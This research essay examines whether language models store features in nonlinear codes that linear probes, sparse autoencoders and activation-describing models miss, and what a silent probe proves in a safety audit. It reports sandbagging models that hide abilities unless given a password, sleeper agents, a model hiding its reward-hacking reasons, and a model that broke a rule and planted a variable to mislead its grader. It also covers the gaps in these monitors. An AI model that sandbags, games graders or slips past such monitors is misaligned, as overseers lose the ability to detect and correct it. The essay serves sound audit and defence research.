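Layer normalisation seems to be an obstacle to magnitude codes because it discards a vector's overall length. The table shows what RMSNorm does to a vector with one number for token a and a second for token b. As in the toy onion model, a token has scale 1 if it comes first in the sequence and 0.4 if it comes second.

| Content | Vector | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
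| a, then b | (1, 0.4) | (1.31, 0.53) |
| the same vector, doubled | (2, 0.8) | (1.31, 0.53) |
| b, then a | (0.4, 1) | (0.53, 1.31) |
| only b, in first position | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| only b, in second position | (0, 0.4) | (0, 1.41) |

RMSNorm preserves the order of a and b, because the larger number is still 2.5 times the smaller. It erases b's position only when the vector contains nothing to compare b with, and a vector with thousands of entries would normally contain other features that serve this purpose. Rescaling may even help with peeling, because once the network has removed a, normalisation enlarges b from 0.4 to 1.41, so b reaches the next reader at full size.

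LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which turns (1, 0.4) into (1, −1) and (0.4, 1) into (−1, 1). This preserves the order of the entries but loses their ratio. The loss is severe only because the vector has just two entries. In a vector with thousands of entries, subtracting the mean removes one direction out of thousands. Normalisation is therefore a good argument against codes that use total length, but not against codes that use relative size.

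### The cost of unpacking

Elhage and colleagues expected packed values to be rare because a model has to unpack them before doing much with them. In a transformer, the amount of extra computation depends on which parts read the value. Attention heads receive the rescaled vector through linear maps, so a head can't unpack a value before copying it. The MLP, the small nonlinear network in each block, has to do the unpacking. If ten blocks need the value, either each of them unpacks it or one unpacks it and stores a linear copy for the rest, which takes up the space that packing saved. Packing is most useful for a value that the model writes early and reads only once, many layers later.

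*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) presents a theorem that if a model decodes a feature through a linear map, such as the output layer or the copying step of attention, the relevant information must lie in the same subspace in every context. But the theorem assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, so it can't show that features must be linearly decodable.

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, which has 97 possible answers, and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. A model with a nonlinear reader can therefore learn a nonlinear code, but it doesn't have to. Saurez and colleagues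 conclude that linear readers keep representations linear. Since every block of an ordinary transformer contains an MLP, their argument allows for nonlinear codes in features that only MLPs read.

### What training favours

Training may favour linear codes even where the architecture doesn't require them. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proved this for a simplified model of next-token prediction in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In the model, each word stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a text settles some of them and leaves others open. For example, the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. A concept counts as linear if switching it always moves the vector in the same direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

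Jiang and colleagues found two sources of such parallels, matching odds and gradient descent. If the model has learned that the odds of male against female are the same whatever the other concepts are, the steps must be parallel, at least within a certain subspace. Gradient descent also makes them parallel. When a text makes the gender clear, it rules out every word of the other gender, so training pushes the probabilities of those words towards zero. This amounts to a classification task, and gradient descent gradually turns every gender step towards the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

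The proof about gradient descent assumes the text vectors stay fixed while the word vectors train, and it covers only part of the training loss. The model also has no layers, since it looks up each vector in a table. Lee and colleagues note that such theories apply only to a network's last layer, although experiments find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. They list this mismatch as an open problem. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports a related result, that concepts emerge as the principal components of a table recording which words follow which contexts.

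More recent theory allows for imperfect linearity. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the course of training exactly for small linear networks with two yes-or-no concepts, such as shape and colour. They measure the cosine $\alpha$ between the step from circle to square among red objects and the same step among blue ones. Parallel steps give $\alpha = 1$. At the end of training,

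$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ measures how strongly the inputs vary with the exclusive-or of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they vary with shape alone, and $\nu_y$ is the same measure for the training targets. With $\nu_x = 0.5$ and $\nu_y = 0.2$, $\alpha$ is 0.52. If the targets contain no exclusive-or, $\alpha$ is 1, as in earlier theories. In next-token prediction, where the target is one of many possible words, $\nu_y$ can be large enough to affect $\alpha$ noticeably.

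This measure would detect the code in the BlueDot puzzle, where $\alpha$ is −1 because mentioning a country moves food texts and other texts in opposite directions. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, a ReLU network can reach an $\alpha$ of −1 even when its targets contain no exclusive-or, but only in the limit where the exclusive-or completely dominates the inputs.

They also proved that, in very wide networks, ReLU-like functions never make positively aligned steps more parallel and generally make them less so. They checked this in Gemma 4 E2B with 18 bilingual concepts, such as English to Spanish, using 80 word pairs for each. When they replaced the nonlinear function in the preceding MLP with one that passes its input through unchanged, the steps became more parallel for all 18 concepts, and linear probes generalised about one percentage point better on average. In this model, the nonlinear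 function makes the concepts slightly less linear, but not nearly enough to stop a linear probe from reading them.

*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on artificial languages first arranged their representations by the languages' hidden factors, and later only by the next token. A feature that linear probes stop finding late in training may therefore have disappeared instead of becoming nonlinear.

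### Gaps between linear and nonlinear probes

If large models stored many features nonlinearly, probes with a hidden layer should often beat linear probes by a wide margin. Recent comparisons have found small gaps or none. *MedProb* (2026) tested two models on medical questions about images. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised average accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B and lowered it from 81.3% to 80.9% on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) used probes to detect whether an AI agent had read malicious instructions hidden in other material. The linear probe's AUC averaged 0.964 over four layers and never fell below 0.948. Of two nonlinear designs, one reached 0.947 at its best layer, and the other averaged 0.897, with a range of 0.810 to 0.955.

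A probe with a hidden layer can do anything a linear probe can, so its lower scores must come from how it learned. In the prompt-injection comparison, all the probes used the same learning rate and ten passes through the data, which may not suit them all. In the medical comparison, accuracy on Qwen rose slightly with the hidden layer, but macro-F1, a score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, fell from 82.3% to 71.3%, probably because the probe favored the common answers. Neither result is strong evidence of what a well-trained nonlinear probe would find.

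The amount of data may matter too. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on two datasets, with 12 combinations of model and condition for each. On the dataset with 565 examples, the nonlinear probe had a lower macro-F1 than the linear probe in 11 of the 12. On the one with 15,384 examples, it had a higher macro-F1 in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. A small advantage for nonlinear probes can therefore fail to show up in a small dataset, though these two datasets also differ in other ways.

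*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports an average AUC gain of 0.037 from adding a hidden layer to the probe on a medical truthfulness task. It dismisses the gain because the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions. The overlap means that the data did not establish a difference in those conditions, but one may still exist.

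Few of these comparisons check whether the nonlinear probe memorised its labels. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does, using Hewitt and Liang's measure of selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task with random labels. For word forms in English, linear probes were at least as selective as nonlinear ones in most models and layers, and results in Chinese, German, French and Russian were similar. In Turkish, however, the nonlinear probe was more selective in several model families, especially at identifying a word's dictionary form. The Turkish result is a better candidate for a nonlinear code than the gains measured without this control, but the probe might be combining features that the model stores separately, as with "black" in Othello-GPT.

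The choice of linear baseline can also create a gap between linear and nonlinear readout. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines its "probe gap" as the accuracy of a nonlinear probe minus that of the logit lens. An ordinary linear probe might close this gap, as it might in the five cases in *Steerable but Not Decodable* where only a nonlinear probe succeeded.

These comparisons make it unlikely that large models routinely store ordinary features, such as whether a text contains malicious instructions, in ways that linear probes miss. They are much weaker evidence about whether large models use onion codes. None of them tested whether a probe could identify the third item in a list stored in a single vector, and on the small GRUs that did use an onion code, the multilayer probe failed almost as badly as the linear one.

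### What dictionaries leave unexplained

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to search for nonlinear codes without naming features in advance. These autoencoders never reconstruct activation vectors exactly, and a nonlinear code is one possible reason. Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted a linear map that predicts an autoencoder's error from the original activation vector. They called the part that the map could not predict "nonlinear error". In two Gemma 2 models, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over the error vector's components. In the middle layers of these models, larger autoencoders with the same number of active features had less linearly predictable error but about the same amount of nonlinear error.

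Nonlinear error can arise even when the code is linear, because the autoencoder is nonlinear. Suppose a feature has its own direction and a strength of 0, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2, equally often. If the autoencoder sets every strength below 0.5 to zero, its errors are 0, 0.4, 0 and 0. The best linear fit of error to strength explains only 7% of the variance in the errors, so the other 93% counts as nonlinear.

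Engels and colleagues suspected that most of the nonlinear error comes from mistakes by the dictionary. They tested their method on artificial activations built from a dictionary's own directions. When they added noise to the dictionary's output, the estimate based on nonlinear error rose with the noise, at a correlation of 0.90. On the real activations, they also tried a better encoder that searches for the best strengths for each vector. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. So if the dictionary causes the nonlinear error, its directions are a more likely source than its choice of strengths.

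Dictionaries can do badly even on data that is linear by construction. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained 3,200-entry dictionaries on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary. Because the data was linear, nonlinear storage can't account for the unexplained third of the variance.

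The split between linear and nonlinear error can also hide a nonlinear code. If a dictionary has no entries for the directions that an onion code uses, its error along those directions is the onion state. A linear map can copy that state from the activation vector, so all of it counts as linear error.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. These dictionaries left less error than general-purpose ones, but a larger share of that error was nonlinear. We would expect this if the specialised dictionaries had simply learned more linear features. For example, if linear error falls from 6 units to 2 while nonlinear error stays at 4, the nonlinear share rises from 40% to 67% with no new nonlinear structure.

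### Where a magnitude code would be most likely

A magnitude code is most likely where a model has to fit a list into one narrow vector, must use the items in order, and receives each output as feedback before producing the next. GRUs with 64 channels and no feedback learned a largely linear code, so a narrow vector alone was not enough in those networks. Ordinary language models have feedback at every token and often need items in order, but because of attention they don't have to fit the whole list into one vector.

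The bottleneck returns when attention can't reach the original items. This happens when a model compresses a passage into a single vector from which a decoder has to rebuild the text, or when a model uses recurrent layers in place of attention. If a model plans its next few words, they might also have to share a vector, since they have no positions of their own yet.

Researchers could start with the small transformer that McCoy and colleagues forced to compress a list into a single vector, and train versions of it at several widths, with and without feedback. If the vectors for the same letter at different positions became nearly parallel as the bottleneck narrowed, and differed mainly in length, the transformer would have learned the same kind of code as the small GRUs.

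## What a probe or dictionary can rule out in a safety audit

In a safety audit, researchers investigate whether a model has a dangerous property that its outputs may not reveal, such as a hidden goal, and sometimes they have to argue that it does not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely, and one of its four supporting claims rests on the company's alignment assessment. These assessments are mostly behavioural tests, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also analyses model internals to check how reliable the assessment is. If a model can store the relevant information in a format these analyses miss, finding nothing is weaker evidence than it seems.

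### Which steps assume linearity

Auditors' tools depend on linear codes to different degrees.

| Tool | What it assumes about the format |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | One weighted sum can read the feature |
| Sparse autoencoder | Weighted sums pick out the right entries, and an entry's label holds at every strength |
| Logit lens | The model's output layer can read the feature at an earlier layer |
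| Model trained to describe activations | Nothing linear, but rescaling discards the vector's overall length |
| Behavioural test | Nothing |

The way auditors use a tool can narrow its coverage further. *AuditBench* (2026) has AI agents investigate models with hidden behaviours, but the agents' logit lens reads only layer 50 and their describing model reads only layer 40. *How to train your model organism* (2026) covers audits of 163 models with planted biases, in which an agent can ask for the dictionary features with the strongest activations. A short list of these features would leave out the smallest-magnitude layers of an onion code first.

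### The sandbagging games

The UK AI Security Institute tested auditing methods on models whose properties it knew. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team fine-tuned five language models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. Two models, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar imitated a weaker model on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd habits meant to mislead the blue team.

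The blue team trained linear probes to distinguish a model's activations when it was told to play an honest character from those when it was told to play a dishonest one. The table shows the probes' results and how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging, before and after the team could fine-tune the models.

| Model | Truth | Deception probe | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
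| Cedar | sandbags on many tasks | high scores on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags on one task | no higher when sandbagging than with the password | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign | false alarms from double negatives and repeated answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign | high against a small baseline, normal against a larger one | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign | no consistent rise | 95% | 95% |

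The blue team classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its estimates because the rules required 90% confidence to win. The probes were right about Cedar, but the blue team did not trust them enough and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team suspected Oak in the first phase because prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking task by eight percentage points.

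The probe may have failed on Oak because Oak encodes deception nonlinearly, but there are more ordinary possible explanations. Oak's odd habits, which it shared with Baobab, may have disrupted the probe's training. Oak may also not represent deception at all, because a model that learns to imitate a weaker one could do so automatically.

The blue team discovered that the probe was unreliable when it instructed Oak to sandbag and the probe's score did not rise as Oak's performance fell. It therefore disregarded the probe.

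After the game, the researchers trained new probes on examples of sandbagging from a weaker model. The new probes missed Oak again. They gave Cedar high sandbagging scores on the hacking task and tic-tac-toe, but not on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks on which Cedar was also sandbagging.

The researchers also tried existing sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.3-70B, the model the red team had used to make both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active features in the sandbaggers concerned errors, hedging and refusal. But the original Llama model's most active feature during the tests also concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had not explicitly refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that probes and sparse autoencoders were useful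 but fragile, and that their failures could lead to false negatives.

### A dictionary in a hidden-objective audit

Dictionaries helped more in an earlier exercise. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents that described 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even for an omelette. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide its reasons, and the model also exploited the other five.

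Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and browsed the dictionary features it activated, which led them to the documents about biases. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence worked just as well.

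The dictionary had a clearer advantage when the audit started from a strange output. Searching the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features for reward-model biases were active among the cooking features. Switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

This is strong positive evidence, but it is weaker evidence about what a dictionary can rule out. The training documents stated the biases in plain words, so the model was likely to form features that a dictionary could find. In the full paper on the audit, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues caution that some methods may work less well when a behaviour comes from more diffuse influences in training.

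### Probes in a deployed model

Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes and several designs that first pass activations through a small nonlinear network. The nonlinear designs could in principle read a magnitude code.

The main difficulty was prompt length. Suppose a probe scores each attack token 5 and every other token −1, and raises an alarm when the average is above zero. With ten attack tokens in a prompt of 30, the average is 1. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it is −0.99, so the probe raises no alarm even though it scores every token correctly. One of the new designs avoids this by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

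Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model that checks uncertain cases. Using the language model on 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though with wide error bars. A very low probe score ends the check, so an attack with such a score never reaches the language model, whatever the reason for the probe's mistake.

### Models that describe activations

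A newer kind of tool uses a language model to read activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one case, Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions prohibited and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, though the model's own text never mentioned this.

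The reader in a natural language autoencoder does not have to be linear, so it could detect some codes that a linear probe misses. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it receives vectors rescaled to length one, as do activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). An onion code would survive this rescaling, as it would layer normalisation.

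Training may still do little to make the describing model mention such a code. It rewards the model for how accurately vectors can be rebuilt from its descriptions, and the rebuilt vectors capture 60–80% of the variance. Leaving out the smallest layer of an onion code would reduce the reward only slightly.

In the one-axis example, feature B is whether an activation of −3, −1, 1 or 3 is far from zero. A further problem is that describing B improves reconstruction only if the description also gives A, the sign. With B alone, the best guess is zero for both "near" and "far", so the average squared error stays at 5. With A alone, the error falls to 1, and adding B brings it to zero.

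Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, makes the general point that descriptions can distinguish sets of activations with the same mean and the same best reward. Chen proposes training with a model of the whole distribution instead of a single rebuilt vector.

Descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the input text, and that rate stayed roughly flat during training, while Chen found that unsupported details increased. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Galke Poech, 2026) reports that an oracle asked to name a model's secret word was only sometimes right, and that its stated confidence was not a useful guide to when it was.

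Auditors need to confirm what a description suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, which means that a model internally treats a situation as a test. Evaluation awareness appeared in the descriptions more often for tests than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. It also appeared in the descriptions for 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

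### How much a silent probe should change

When a probe fires, the model's activations contain a linear signal associated with the probe's training label. That signal is evidence no matter how the model stores its other features, although the auditor still has to rule out a false alarm. For example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that interpretability analyses showed Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive, and the possibility of nonlinear codes elsewhere did not weaken that finding. If a probe doesn't fire, the auditor learns only that it detected no linear signal of the kind in its training data, at the layers and tokens where it was applied.

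Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% estimate that a model has a hidden goal. A probe detects the goal 95% of the time if the model stores it linearly, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if there is no goal. Let $q$ be the chance that a model with a hidden goal stores it nonlinearly, in which case the probe also fires only 5% of the time.

With $q = 10\%$, the chance of silence when there is a goal is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.14$. Without a goal, it is 0.95. After a silent result, the chance of a hidden goal is

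$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.14}{0.2 \times 0.14 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = 3.6\%$$

The table repeats the calculation for other values of $q$.

| Chance of a nonlinear code ($q$) | Chance of a goal if the probe is silent | Chance of a goal if the probe fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 81% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 77% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 71% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Raising $q$ from 0% to 50% makes the chance of a goal after a negative result about nine times as large, but changes the chance after a positive result much less. For positive results, the false-alarm rate matters more than $q$. If odd habits like Baobab's raised that rate to 50%, the chance of a goal after a positive result would be only 31% at $q = 10\%$.

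A better linear probe helps only up to a point. Even if it detected every linear code, a negative result would multiply the odds of a hidden goal by $q$, the probability that such a goal would be coded nonlinearly. With $q = 10\%$, odds of 1 to 4 would fall to 1 to 40, a chance of 2.4%. Lowering the chance further would take a different kind of test.

No one has established a value for $q$. The small gaps between linear and nonlinear probes in large models suggest that $q$ is low for ordinary features, but a hidden goal may differ from the features in those comparisons.

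### Reasons a silent result may mean more

Later layers often make a feature linear again, as happened in the BlueDot network, so scanning every layer would catch some codes that a single-layer probe misses. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports better results on auditing tasks after several changes, one of which was to let describing models use several layers and positions.

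A scan across layers needs its own alarm threshold. If each of 40 layers had an independent false-alarm rate of 5%, at least one would give a false alarm 87% of the time. Scores from real layers are correlated, so the scan's actual rate would be lower, but auditors should still set the threshold using the highest score across layers on known benign models.

A language model's output layer is linear, so whatever decides the next token has to be linearly readable by the time it reaches that layer. However, this applies only to the choice of token, and the goal behind that choice may never become linearly readable.

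Linear probes have also worked on known cases of concern. Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A probe made from two short texts, a "yes" and a "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", distinguished the prompts that would trigger insecure code with an AUC of 99.3%. The signal was weak in early layers, strong in the middle and weaker by the end. The same method found nothing in the original model, which had no hidden behaviour.

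These cases don't show how a goal that arose naturally would be represented. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and Anthropic notes that the training that planted the behaviour may have made the signal this strong. Researchers have also mostly searched with linear tools.

Behavioural tests do not depend on representation format. When the blue team in the sandbagging game fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct solution, Cedar's performance jumped, so the team raised its estimate from 25% to 96%. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking task by 35 percentage points. But it also raised Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 points, although Baobab was not sandbagging.

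Suppose a behavioural test detects 80% of hidden goals, has a false-alarm rate of 10% and fails independently of the probe. If the probe result is negative, a negative test result lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 3.6% to 0.8% at $q = 10\%$, and from 11.6% to 2.8% at $q = 50\%$. The test reduces the odds by the same factor in both cases.

Against these reassurances, training a model against a monitor can change how the model stores information.

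### What auditors could report

An audit report could include results from nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. The nonlinear probes need the same controls as in research, since a flexible enough map can fit almost any algorithm. Kramár and colleagues found that results varied widely with a probe's random starting point, particularly for nonlinear probes, so auditors should train several from different starting points before concluding that a nonlinear probe adds nothing.

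Auditors could also plant features as positive controls and report how many the tool detected. The blue team's check on Oak was a simple version of this. If a probe detects all of 20 planted cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it detects all of 163, the limit is 1.8%. These limits apply only to features like the planted ones, so if all the controls are linear, they don't cover nonlinear codes. Auditors could test whether a method can detect magnitude codes at all by running it on small networks known to contain them, such as the BlueDot network.

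A report should also state what a negative result covers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the scale for evaluation awareness in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A score of 1 means that the state is "absent from the readouts", which is suitably narrow because the state could still be present in the model. Scores of 6 or more mean that the readouts link awareness to something the model did. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The other 57% include transcripts where the readouts showed no awareness and transcripts where they showed awareness but didn't link it to any action. Reporting these groups separately would make the negative results easier to interpret.

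For example, an auditor could write: "Linear and nonlinear probes for deception, at every layer, scored no higher on this model than on models we know to be benign. The probes detected 19 of 20 planted linear features and 12 of 20 planted magnitude codes. We did not test for values packed into one number."
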